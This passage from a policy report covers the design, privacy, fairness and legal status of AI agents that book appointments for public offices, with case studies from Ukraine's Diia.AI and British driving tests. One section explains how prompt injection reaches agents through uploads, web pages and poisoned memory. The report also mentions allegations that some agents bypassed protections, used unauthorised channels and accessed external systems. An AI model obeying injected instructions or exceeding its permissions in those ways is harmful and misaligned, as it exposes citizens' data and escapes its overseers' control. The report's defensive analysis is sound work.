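With the first design, the agent might have a "find appointments" tool that accepts any name. If Jelena's former partner persuades the model that he is Jelena, the tool will return her appointments. Only an instruction in the model's prompt protects her privacy, and the model may misapply it.

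With the second design, the tool is called "show my appointments" and takes no name. The portal adds the identity from the login, outside the conversation, and the booking system returns only that person's records. Whatever the former partner types, he sees his own appointments. The agent could manage with five tools:

- list free slots for a service
- hold a slot
- book the held slot for the logged-in citizen
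- show that citizen's appointments
- cancel one of them.

The portal would add a relative only if a valid permission was on file. No tool would let the agent search the whole database, export a list or open a case file.

Under the security principle of *least privilege*, an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. According to Legal 500, the ICO mentions this as an emerging way to control agents, along with limits on tools and human approval for high-risk actions. The ICO's January report cites an agent connected to databases it doesn't need as an example of a poorly built system. The World Economic Forum likewise recommends that agents have "clearly circumscribed mandates", though its report doesn't discuss tool design.

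Under the narrow design, the agent can't help somebody who has lost their login or find an appointment that a clerk entered under a misspelled name, so staff have to handle those cases. The agent can also still make mistakes with the citizen's own bookings, such as cancelling the wrong one. If somebody has taken over the citizen's login, the booking system will treat the intruder as the citizen.

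An office can better protect privacy by limiting a booking agent to the records of the person who logged in and of relatives who have given permission. One mistake or one persuasive caller could then expose only those people, whereas an agent with broad access could expose anybody in the country. Staff who handle exceptions will still need wider access, and that access needs limits too. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, examined how one member of the Department of Government Efficiency's team had access to three federal payment systems in 2025. That employee could view, copy and print the data, according to TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*.

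### Instructions in ordinary text

A language model receives the office's rules, the citizen's message and the results of its tool calls as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. Somebody can therefore write a sentence that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it. This is called *prompt injection*.

Malicious instructions can reach a booking agent through the chat, but also through a document that a citizen uploads, a web page the agent reads or a comment attached to an older booking. The ICO warns that these instructions can spread across connected systems when an agent retrieves outside information and updates records automatically. Inside Privacy adds that attackers may plant false information in an agent's memory. A booking agent can avoid much of this risk by reading few outside sources and starting each conversation without any memory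 of other citizens.

A permission check in the booking system can stop one citizen from seeing another's appointments, however the request is worded. Programmers can still make a mistake in the check, but they can test a few dozen lines of ordinary code far more thoroughly than a language model. Telling the model to ignore hostile instructions also helps, but the model may fail to do so. A filter that blocks suspicious messages helps too, but it can misjudge what a message means, and people can reword messages to get past it.

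Limiting an agent's permissions also matters when nobody is attacking it. Legal 500 reports that the ICO made enquiries with AI laboratories after allegations that some agents had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed external systems. Those agents had far more freedom than a booking agent needs. A booking agent with five tools and no general internet access would have much less to misuse.

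### How Ukraine's Diia.AI handles personal data

Ukraine has published the most detailed description of a government agent designed to keep personal data away from the language model. The agent, Diia.AI, opened in September 2025 on the state's Diia portal and later moved into its mobile app. At the mobile launch it could produce residence and income certificates and take payments for traffic fines, according to razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen*. That list does not include booking appointments, but these services involve similar enough steps to make the comparison useful.

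Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, an article by a trade group that quotes the supplier Kitsoft at length, describes the path of a request:

1. The citizen logs in, consents and types a request.
2. A filter removes names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers.
3. The language model receives only the substance, such as "the user wants to open a business".
4. The model selects a service through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that tells it which services exist, which details each one requires and what comes back.
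5. The Diia system adds the citizen's personal data and shows them the result.

To book an appointment, the model would need to know only that someone wants a passport appointment at a particular police station as soon as possible. Diia could add the person's name after the model had finished.

Official accounts differ on what happens to the identifiers. According to Digital State UA, they are removed completely before the request reaches the model. dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us* reports Oleksandr Bornyakov, Ukraine's acting digital minister, as saying that software encodes the data, sends them to the AI and decodes the reply. Both accounts could be true if the software replaces each name with a meaningless code and restores the name afterwards. But data that Diia can decode are still personal data when Diia holds them, so the difference matters for an impact assessment.

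Other official statements cover only part of the data. Fedorov, who was minister at the launch, wrote that data from state registries are shielded from the cloud model. The OECD's policy database entry on the system describes a local part inside Diia's secure perimeter and a part in Google's cloud, but neither statement covers what the citizen types. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation runs Gemini, Google's language model, on Google's Vertex AI platform. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* says that personal data do not enter the "public" Gemini model, which leaves open what a private copy on the same platform receives.

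A personal-data filter also has technical limits that regulation can't remove. It can find a document number by its format, but it may miss that "I need a new passport before my chemotherapy starts" reveals an illness, because the sentence contains no name or number. It has to delete the citizen's home address but keep the address of the police station where the appointment is. If a parent has two children, it has to replace their names with "child 1" and "child 2" so that the model can book for the right one. None of these accounts cites an independent test of how often the filter fails.

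Bornyakov said that by the time of the mobile launch, Diia.AI had issued more than 350,000 certificates in response to more than six million requests. He said a very large part of the requests came from people trying to trick the assistant, so the ratio of one certificate to about 17 requests isn't a success rate. The ministry had to add another layer of protection, he said.

These attacks are a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. If an instruction to the model failed only once in 100,000 requests, six million requests would produce about 60 failures. Real attackers would succeed more often, because they can repeat whatever worked. The government has not published how many attempts succeeded.

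### Impact assessments and the rules for agents

Anyone planning a British booking agent in late 2026 has to apply general data protection law, because the rules for agents are unfinished. The ICO's position is that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Its January report was not formal guidance. The ICO asked for evidence between 8 October and 20 November, and later that month the Global Privacy Assembly, an international group of regulators, adopted a resolution on agents that the ICO had co-sponsored. Malcolm expects to publish guidance in spring 2027.

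British and EU law require an organisation to carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks to people, before it processes their data in a way that is likely to put them at high risk. A national booking agent probably needs one, since it uses new technology on a large scale and some appointments reveal illness. The most useful assessment would follow a single booking from the first message to the deletion of the last record, and list every program and company that receives data along the way. It should then do the same for bookings that involve a shared phone, a former partner, a carer or a malicious document. The office should update the assessment whenever the agent gets a new tool, because even one can give it access to a whole database.

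People may need to give health information to book certain appointments. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO has warned that their consent may not be valid unless they have a genuine choice. Public bodies often have other legal grounds for using such data, but it would still be sensible to offer a telephone line or counter for people who don't want to share it with a chatbot. Separate rules apply if an agent's refusal to book an appointment amounts to an automated decision.

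Some offices will also be tempted to reuse the conversations. For example, a request for an immigration appointment contains information that an enforcement department might want. According to Legal 500, the ICO says that an agent's ability to find a new use for personal data doesn't make that use compatible with the original purpose. Reuse could also deter people from making appointments if they fear that their requests will reach the immigration police.

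### Keeping conversations and controlling suppliers

An office needs its stored conversations to find wrongful refusals and repair mistakes, but those conversations can leak. The American chatbot America.gov avoids the problem for now by requiring no account and promising in its privacy policy not to retain messages, according to Engadget. Its operators haven't explained how they will keep that promise once people can apply for passports there. The order that created the chatbot tells agencies to keep control of their own records and avoid a central federal record on Americans, TechRadar reports. In March 2026, the GAO warned that federal agencies do not always have the technology and resources to protect privacy when they use AI.

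A booking office has to keep some data, but it can keep two records for different periods. It would keep a short log of the request number, the time, the service, the tool calls and their results for as long as citizens can complain. It could delete the full conversation much sooner, perhaps 60 days after the appointment, unless somebody has complained.

Refusals are the exception because they lead to no appointment. The 60 days would have to run from the conversation, and many people who were wrongly refused will not complain in that time. Auditors should check a sample of refusals before the office deletes the records. When they find a mistake, the office needs to keep similar conversations until it has contacted the people affected.

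Outside suppliers may also hold copies of the conversations. A single phone booking can pass through a phone company, a speech-recognition service, a cloud host and the company that makes the language model. The contracts should state who can read the conversations, in which country, for how long, and whether the supplier may train models on them. Training is the hardest to undo, because personal data may remain in the model after the transcripts are deleted. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous.

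Contracts also have to state who is responsible for routine work such as security updates. Between August 2022 and March 2023, a hacker had access to the website of ACRO, the British office that issues police certificates. According to the ICO's *ACRO reprimanded following cyber security failings*, ACRO had hired companies to handle security updates but had not made clear who was responsible for the critical ones. The break-in may have affected up to 10,920 people, and the exposed data included passport details and criminal records. The hacker could not reach ACRO's core systems because the office had separated its website from them.

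## Fair access when appointments are scarce

When an office has fewer slots than applicants, each booking makes someone else wait. An agent can change who waits, so it can contribute to an unfair result even when it books the right service for the right person on the right day.

### How agents change the odds

Suppose 300 people want an appointment and the office has 100 slots, which it releases at random times over a month. Whoever sees a free slot first can take it. If all 300 check the website equally often, each has a one-in-three chance of getting a slot.

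If 300 people compete for 100 slots on equal terms, each has a one in three chance of getting one. If 60 of them then get agents that check every few seconds, those 60 people take the first 60 slots. The other 240 compete for the remaining 40, so their chance falls to one in six. Without agents, the 60 could have expected 20 slots between them, so they gain 40 that would otherwise have gone to other people.

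Once 100 people have agents, nobody else gets an appointment. If all 300 have equally fast agents, each person's chance is one in three again, and the only lasting change is far more traffic on the office's website. In practice, the advantage of having an agent would be smaller, because some of the slots agents find won't suit their users.

British driving test slots appear in much the same way. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) releases a week of tests every Monday at 6am, 24 weeks ahead, but earlier slots can appear at any time, such as when somebody cancels. According to DVSA's *Driving test appointments*, most test centres have no waiting list, and the agency can't notify learners when a slot becomes free. It tells those who want an earlier date to keep checking. It also limits how often they can search, which slows down simple bots, but software is still much better suited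 to repeated checking than somebody with a job.

### Ways to share out the slots

*First come, first served* is easy to run, and no official has to judge whose case matters more. It seems fair when the order reflects how long people have waited, as it does at a counter. Online, the appointment usually goes to whoever clicks first, so a person who has searched for three months has no advantage over one who started this morning.

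With a waiting list, citizens would tell the office's agent once which dates and places suit them, and the booking system would offer each free slot to the person who had waited longest. People would gain nothing by constantly checking for new slots. The office would have to give people a few hours to reply, so some slots for the next morning would go unused. When a reader of DVSA's blog suggested a queue for each test centre, the agency replied in *Listening, learning, changing* (2026) that this would be a significant change and would need careful thought about fairness. It also pointed out that learners can currently choose their own date.

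A waiting list treats someone whose residence permit expires on Friday the same as someone with six months left. *Priority by need* puts urgent cases first, but it gives everyone a reason to claim urgency, and a language model can write a persuasive claim for anyone. Offices can limit this by relying on facts they can check, such as the expiry date in their own files. A threatened eviction is harder to check, so a person has to assess it.

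Giving one group priority also makes others wait longer. When Britain was short of lorry drivers during the pandemic, DVSA put vocational tests first and nearly doubled their number by July 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). In late 2023 it moved qualified staff from other jobs to car tests. This helped provide about 145,000 more car tests than expected in six months, but waits for vocational tests grew.

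In a *lottery*, the office collects requests for a week and then draws the winners. Fast agents have no advantage, and everybody in the example has a one in three chance again, as long as nobody can enter twice. But a lottery doesn't account for need, and at those odds about 13% of applicants would lose five draws in a row. The office could give earlier losers a better chance in the next draw, which would make the lottery more like a queue.

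These methods suit different slots, so an office can combine them. It could reserve some slots for urgent cases, hold a draw for each weekly release and offer cancellations to a waiting list. It should publish the rules, because when an agent tells a citizen that the first free slot is in six weeks, the citizen can't tell who was offered the earlier ones.

### What happened to British driving tests

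Bulk booking and resale began long before AI agents. The official average wait for a British driving test rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The pandemic had prevented about 1.1 million tests, demand kept growing, and DVSA struggled to recruit examiners.

The National Audit Office describes two kinds of business that took advantage of the shortage. Cancellation checkers use bots to look for free slots and then alert the learner or try to book the slot. Resellers book slots using one learner's licence details and sell the slots to another learner. The buyer first books any available test, and the reseller then swaps the two bookings.

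Instructors could legitimately use swaps to give an early test to whichever pupil was ready. But the booking system didn't check whether the person making a booking was the learner or instructor whose licence number they used. Swaps rose from 39,000 in 2019 to 327,000 in 2024, or 17% of all tests. Some learners had more than 100 swaps in their name, and third parties sometimes used learners' details without their knowledge.

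In a DVSA call for evidence, 31% of the 21,656 people who answered a question about resellers had used one. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the share among all learners could be lower. Some reseller customers had paid up to £500 for a test that normally costs £62. Touts offered instructors up to £250 a month for their logins, according to a BBC investigation cited in Lancefield's *New driving test booking rules come into force* (2026).

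Technical defences against bots didn't last. Bot developers defeated one important protection within a day, and web requests to DVSA's driving test booking system rose from about 10 million to 50 million a day in the year to September 2025. DVSA couldn't tell which bookings came from bots, so it didn't know how many people wanted a test. *Improving car driving test booking rules* reports that DVSA removed 8,803 automated responses, 8.6% of the total, from its consultation on new booking rules.

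Learners without bots also changed how they booked. Some booked a test before their first lesson, and others took a slot anywhere in the country, hoping to move it closer to home later. In September 2025, learners with a test booked in Inverness lived an average of 133 kilometres away. Some may have been students staying nearby, but booking far from home can block slots that local learners need.

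The government changed the rules in 2026. DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* sets out the main ones:

- Since 31 March, learners can change a booking twice instead of six times.
- Since 12 May, only the learner can book or manage a test.
- Since 9 June, learners can move a test only to one of the three nearest centres, or back to the one they first booked.

By the end of July, the share of appointments still available had risen from 7.7% to 11.8%, and the number of centres with the maximum wait of 24 weeks had fallen from 182 to 143. But the median time between booking and taking a test had risen from 9.0 to 11.1 weeks. DVSA had expected this increase because it had closed the unofficial routes to earlier tests. In October the median was down to 10.3 weeks.

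The rules are not the only reason availability improved. DVSA had 157 more examiners in July than a year earlier, and it conducted over 120,000 more tests in the first four months of the financial year than in the same months of 2025. More tests shorten waits whatever the booking rules are. DVSA is also replacing its booking system, but the new one "will not create more tests", according to DVSA's *New driving test booking service* (2026).

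The longer median doesn't show that access became less fair either. People who would once have paid to jump the queue may now be waiting with everybody else. To find out whether access became less fair, DVSA would have to compare the waits of different groups and include people who never managed to book. In October 2025, an estimated 680,000 people had passed their theory test but weren't in the booking system, although the agency expected only about half of them to book.

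The official measure of waiting time was misleading too. It was based on the first week in which at least 10% of slots were still free. The National Audit Office noted that if DVSA had let people book only 18 weeks ahead instead of 24, the reported wait would have dropped from 22 weeks to 18 without anybody getting a test sooner. DVSA started publishing additional measures in June (DVSA, 2026). An office that uses a booking agent would do better to measure the wait from a citizen's first request, including requests that fail.

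In France, touts have similarly taken free appointments at prefectures, the state offices that handle residence permits, and sold them to migrants. The stakes are higher than for most learner drivers, because a migrant who can't get an appointment may lose the right to work.

### Are AI agents already flooding public services?

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for signs that AI is overloading public services. They define *agentic flooding* as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a service. They count ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents, so their definition of an agent is wider than the one this report uses for booking agents.

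The researchers examined 13 areas of government in 12 countries. A language model with web search suggested 2,288 services and collected evidence on most of them, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use.
- There was evidence that demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- An official or another reputable source had attributed the change to AI.

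Fewer than one in 20 of the suggested services qualified, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials had blamed AI in 58 of the cases.

These cases can't show that AI caused the surges. An official who blames AI may be wrong, and demand also changes with policy and the economy. Some of the surges began before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Only 25 cases include figures on volume over time, and the researchers didn't include any unaffected services for comparison. They say the data support no causal or statistical claims.

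In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to produce legally sophisticated text cheaply. German social courts, for example, received some submissions of more than 4,000 pages. People usually handled the rest of the process themselves, and agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident". None of the paper's ten illustrative cases is about appointments.

This is only slightly reassuring for a booking office. Officials can often recognise AI-written text, but a booking form filled in by an agent may look exactly like one from a person. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are harder to notice. The driving-test bots also show that ordinary software can overwhelm a calendar. Consumer agents could let people who can't write a bot and don't know a reseller check constantly for appointments. That might spread the advantage more evenly, but the most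 capable agents cost money, so wealthier people could benefit first.

### Remedies and the people they shut out

Governments had explicitly responded to the surge in 56% of the cases. In 14 of the 84, they made the service harder to use, for example by limiting access. Such measures are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but Schmitz and colleagues warn that they mostly deter people who are poor, vulnerable or less confident online. The table applies this concern to appointments, and the suggestions in its last column would reduce the harm but not eliminate it.

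| Remedy | What it can prevent | Whom it may shut out | How to reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Bookings in false or borrowed names | People without a digital identity or valid papers | Let them book provisionally and check their identity at the counter |
| Limit per person | Hoarding and repeated swaps | Parents who book for several children, and people whose illness forces them to change dates | Count appointments per applicant, and let staff make exceptions |
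| Fee | Speculative bookings | People with little money or no bank card | Exempt them, or refund a deposit when they attend |
| In-person step | Bulk booking from a distance | Disabled people, carers, shift workers and people in remote areas | Offer the step at local libraries or by home visit |
| Block on automated visitors | Simple bots | People who rely on an agent because of a disability | Offer approved agents an interface with the same limits as the website |

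Identity checks and personal limits work well together against resellers, who need many names, but they don't remove the speed advantage in the example. Each of the 60 people with agents is real and wants one appointment, so even a strict limit of one per person would leave everyone else with a one in six chance. Only a different way of allocating slots, such as a draw or a waiting list, would change that.

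Fees deter resellers only if they are high enough to make unsold slots expensive, and fees that high would also exclude some of the people who can't afford the resellers' prices. In many places, charging people to apply for a welfare service is also illegal. Tests meant to distinguish people from software are becoming less useful because software can now pass many of them.

The British ban on booking driving tests for others shows how a measure against resellers can affect people who need help. A friend or relative can still help a learner book, but only if the two are together, so a woman who has always dealt with official websites for her brother can't book his test from another city. In August 2026, three months after the ban began, DVSA announced plans to work with charities and disability driving instructors on a way for eligible learners to appoint a representative. An office that introduces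 such a ban should have this kind of exception ready on the first day.

The guidance on the new rules doesn't mention AI agents. A company that runs an agent for learners looks much like the cancellation services the ban was meant to stop, whereas an agent on the learner's own computer is closer to a web browser. Offices that write similar rules should state which of these they allow.

### When the agent serves some people worse

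When appointments are scarce, a caller whom the agent misunderstands may find the slot gone by the time they ring again. A group that the agent serves slightly worse can therefore end up with far fewer appointments.

Accents are one known source of such differences. English-language tests by Ray and colleagues showed that accents affect some suppliers' agents far more than others. An office can't tell from those tests how well an agent would understand a Vietnamese speaker who rings a German office. Before buying a voice agent, the office needs to test it in the languages and accents of its own callers. The tests should include people who stammer or whose speech has changed after a stroke.

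Suppose an agent completes 95% of all bookings, but only 60% for a group that makes up a tenth of callers. It would therefore complete almost 99% for everyone else. The office would see a good overall result even though four in ten callers from that group failed to get an appointment.

Written chat avoids mishearing and can help deaf people and people who find official forms confusing. It is less useful to people who can't read well. Time limits can also cause trouble for people who use a screen reader or type with one hand. Learners, for example, have 15 minutes to complete a booking once they select a driving test. The office should let people ask for more time before it offers the slot to someone else.

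Other people can't start a booking at all. British learners must give an email address, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), and somebody without a phone can't receive a login code by text message. Only four of the 12 countries that Schmitz and colleagues examined have a mandatory digital identity system, so offices in the other eight can't assume that every applicant has a digital identity.

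Scheduling software can also treat people unequally after they have booked. Clinics sometimes put two patients in the same slot because they expect one of them not to come. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied this practice with data from a clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than its other patients. Software that predicted absences and chose the most efficient schedule double-booked Black patients more often, so they spent longer in the waiting room. When the researchers also told the software to reduce the difference in waiting time between racial groups, they could eliminate it with almost no loss of efficiency.

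That study is about scheduling software that predates today's agents, but a public office could repeat the mistake. DVSA lost about 52,000 tests in 2024–25 because learners didn't turn up, so double-booking could look like an easy way to avoid wasting slots. But the people most likely to miss an appointment may be those with unreliable buses or unpredictable shifts, and double-booking their slots could make them wait longer. An earlier reminder or an easier way to change the date would help them more.

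### What a channel without AI needs

Some people can't or don't want to use an agent. In June 2022, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the state could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who struggled with the website and offered another route to those who still couldn't apply. Appointment booking needs a similar alternative, by telephone and at a counter.

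A telephone line alone doesn't make access fair. According to DVSA's *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*, British learner drivers who can't book online can ring the agency and agree to the terms verbally. But the staff who answer see only the slots on the website, so a caller who has waited 20 minutes is competing with everybody searching online, including people with bots.

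Reserving slots for callers and visitors would protect them. Suppose 60 of the 240 people without agents use the telephone or the counter. If the office reserves 20 of its 100 slots for them, their chance of getting one rises from one in six back to one in three. But people with agents take 60 of the other 80 slots, which leaves 20 for the 180 people who search the website themselves. Their chance falls to one in nine.

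The reserved share therefore works best if the office also removes the advantage of speed. If it assigned the other 80 slots by lottery, each of the 240 people online would have a one in three chance, the same as those who ring or visit.

To set the share of appointments reserved for telephone callers, the office could count abandoned calls and ask local advice centres how many people need help. Last year's telephone bookings aren't enough on their own, because they exclude everyone who gave up before getting through. The reserved slots should cover the same dates and offices as the others, or callers will get only the times nobody else wanted. Any still free a day or two beforehand can go to people on the waiting list.

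Staff must be able to book, change and cancel appointments themselves, including ones that the agent got wrong. If they only type the caller's words into the same agent, callers will face the same mistakes as people who use it directly. People should be able to reach staff without trying the agent first. Those without a phone or email address need a printed confirmation.

The office should then compare how long people wait in each channel, from their first attempt to the appointment. If callers regularly wait three weeks longer than people who use the agent, the office needs to reserve more slots for callers or put more staff on the phones.

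## When an automatic booking is a legal decision, and who answers for it

Most bookings don't change anyone's rights, because a citizen simply picks a time and the office agrees to see them. But an agent can also refuse a booking, offer only dates that are too late, or cancel an appointment, and some of these acts may be decisions that software can't legally make alone.

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Britain has loosened its version, and Germany and Austria have further rules on decisions that an authority issues automatically.

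### What counts as a decision

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a lender that received the unfavourable result turned her down. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

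The Court ruled that Article 22 could apply to the score itself. An act has to meet three conditions:

- It is a decision.
- It rests solely on automated processing.
- It has a legal effect on the person, or a similarly significant one.

The score counted as a decision because banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's final answer counted, companies could escape the rule by splitting the scoring and the final answer between them. The applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 itself.

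Suppose an agent labels housing requests "urgent" or "routine", and a clerk uses the label to book an interview. If the clerk almost always follows the label, a court could treat the label as the decision. The same could apply in any office that puts a clerk at the end of an automated process.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an office can break it even if no citizen complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A passport office will usually need a law that authorises the decision, because it has no contract with applicants, and their consent means little if they have no other way to get a passport. That law must at least give people the right to have someone at the office step in, to give their own view and to challenge the decision.

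A citizen who approves a slot is a human in the loop, but their approval probably doesn't count as human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR, which refers to intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation responsible for the data. The approval still matters because a citizen who picks one of ten dates has made the choice themselves, which isn't the case when the system tells them "you can't book here".

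### Four things a booking agent does

No court appears to have ruled on any of the acts in the table, so the last column is a prediction. It assumes no staff are involved.

| What the agent does | Is it a decision? | Is the effect significant? | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers a free slot | Doubtful | Rarely | Probably not |
| Refuses a booking because the person is ineligible | Yes | Yes, if the appointment is the only way to apply for something important | Often |
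| Offers only dates after a deadline | Arguable | Yes, if the person loses a right | Unclear |
| Cancels after a no-show | Yes | Depends on what the person loses with the appointment | Sometimes |

Offering a slot may not count as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the preamble describes these decisions as "evaluating personal aspects" of somebody, and an agent that offers everyone the first free slot doesn't evaluate anyone. A lawyer could argue that evaluation isn't required, since Article 22 doesn't contain those words, but offering a routine passport slot would still not have a significant effect.

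An automatic booking can become a legal decision when the agent ranks people. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decisions, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency, which is automated decision-making if there is no meaningful human involvement. An agent that gives some housing applicants earlier interviews because it predicts their cases are more urgent does much the same.

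Refusals are the clearest case. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and an agent that writes "you can't apply for this permit" likewise turns someone away before an official has seen their application. The office has a good defence, that the agent refused only an appointment, if the person can still apply by post and the agent tells them so. If an appointment is the only way to apply, the agent's refusal is as final as the refusal of credit.

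If the agent gives someone a date after the deadline, the office can argue that the calendar was full and a clerk would have found the same dates, so the shortage caused the loss and the agent only reported it. This argument is much less convincing if a neighbouring office had an earlier slot free, or if the office had reserved slots for urgent cases and the agent failed to offer one. Article 22 concerns the effect on the person, so it doesn't help the office that nobody intended to decide anything about the permit.

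A cancellation after a no-show takes away something the citizen already had, but someone renewing a passport can rebook. The record of the absence may do more harm than the cancellation, for example if it leads to a benefit sanction. Even if a human imposes the sanction, the reasoning in SCHUFA could make the record itself a decision if that person accepts the agent's record in nearly every case. A simple rule such as "two missed appointments, no booking for 60 days" can also fall under these provisions, since the ICO says that automated decision-making need not involve AI.

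In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court reaffirmed that calculating such a score is automated decision-making, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*. Such a small sum suggests that everyday refusals can fall under the rule, although the dispute was about how much the credit agency had to explain.

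heise's *ECJ* reports that the Court required an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used and how. For a refused booking, a useful explanation would be "You entered a date of birth that makes you 15, and this service starts at 16." A general description of language models would not help. The office also can't rely on the model's own explanation of a refusal, because the model may produce a plausible reason that had no influence on the result. If ordinary code applies the eligibility rule, the office can copy the reason from the log.

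The limits of Article 22 may still change. An Austrian dispute about an online retailer's automated risk scoring also reached the Court in November 2025, according to *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* (Westphal, 2025).

### Britain's right of challenge

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) rewrote Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR. The section took full effect on 5 February 2026 under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6)* (2026). The new text still covers decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, and it defines a decision as "solely automated" if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

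An office may now make most such decisions by software alone, without a special law or the person's consent. But it must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a member of staff step in. The ICO describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* objected that the change takes away people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them.

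The stricter rule still applies to special category data, such as health information. A significant decision based even partly on such data may be fully automated only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Automatically refusing a hospital appointment because of a patient's medical history therefore needs a much firmer legal basis than automatically refusing a passport appointment because of the applicant's age.

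If both Houses of Parliament approve, ministers can also make regulations defining significant decisions and meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to settle whether booking an appointment is a significant decision. For now, offices have the ICO's draft guidance, published for consultation in March 2026. The draft proposes a broad meaning of "decision", according to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*.

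A British office may still have to provide human review when a booking is too minor for these provisions. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that many automated decisions outside the provisions need such review under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. The review also has to be timely, because a reply in four weeks doesn't help someone whose permit expires on Friday.

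### Is an appointment an administrative act?

Under German law, separately from data protection, it also matters whether a booking is an *administrative act* (*Verwaltungsakt*). This is a measure by which an authority settles an individual case under public law, with direct legal effect for someone outside the authority. Tax assessments and building permits are typical examples. People can challenge such an act, but it normally becomes final if they don't do so in time.

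Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*) allows software to issue an administrative act on its own if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor room for its own assessment. The rule dates from 1 January 2017, according to Ludwigs and Velling. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, permits public broadcasters to issue broadcasting fee notices automatically.

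A confirmed passport appointment is probably not an administrative act. It sets the time of the visit without deciding anything about the passport, so section 35a doesn't prevent an agent from issuing it. "We have no slots this week" is likewise a statement about the calendar. "You are not entitled to apply" comes much closer to deciding a case, and if it does decide one, an agent may not issue it unless a law allows this.

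An agent that books appointments for a jobcentre could issue a legally binding summons, while the same software at a passport office would only make an arrangement. German social law expressly treats an order to report in person to the employment agency as an administrative act, because the person has a duty to obey it. Tax and social law also have their own rules on automation, which let authorities fully automate an administrative act unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case (Guckelberger, 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*).

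Citizens don't necessarily benefit when an appointment is not an administrative act. German courts generally let people challenge a procedural step only together with the final decision, and someone who never gets an appointment may never receive a final decision. They can sue the authority for inaction, but normally only after three months, so someone with four days left on a permit would have to ask a court for an urgent order.

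Germany may soon relax section 35a. A draft from the interior ministry would let each authority decide whether to automate, without a specific law for each use, according to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*. Officials would still have to handle cases that strongly affect fundamental rights or need complex balancing, and cases where the applicant gives an understandable reason for wanting a closer look. The draft was due in cabinet on 2 December 2026, but dpa-AFX's overview of that day's measures, *ROUNDUP/Behördenwirrwarr und Berichte* (2026), doesn't include it. *Bürokratieabbau*, which relays a Reuters report, gives the following week as the likely date. Parliament would then have to pass the draft, so the existing section 35a still applied in early December.

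Austria has gone further. On 23 September 2026, the lower house of its parliament voted to let authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, with or without AI. Until now, a person had to approve every official decision (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). The law also covers chatbots that help people submit applications, according to *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026). Press reports called the upper house's consent a formality, and the law takes effect at the end of the day it is officially published.

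The safeguards are more concrete than those in the GDPR. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that the authority must run test phases, keep checking that the decisions are lawful, label them as automated and be able to intervene at any time. The government will list the suitable fields in a regulation, and the responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, said that only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications, would qualify. People can object within two weeks without giving a reason. An objection cancels the automated decision retroactively, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, and the authority has to decide again.

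This remedy would work better for wrongful cancellations than for wrongful refusals. If an objection voided a cancellation, the citizen would have their appointment back, provided nobody else had taken the slot. Voiding a refusal would still leave them without an appointment.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a booking agent

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by what they are for. It concerns offices in the member states, so Serbia's and Britain's public offices are generally outside it. Its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and two entries come close to booking:

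- AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them
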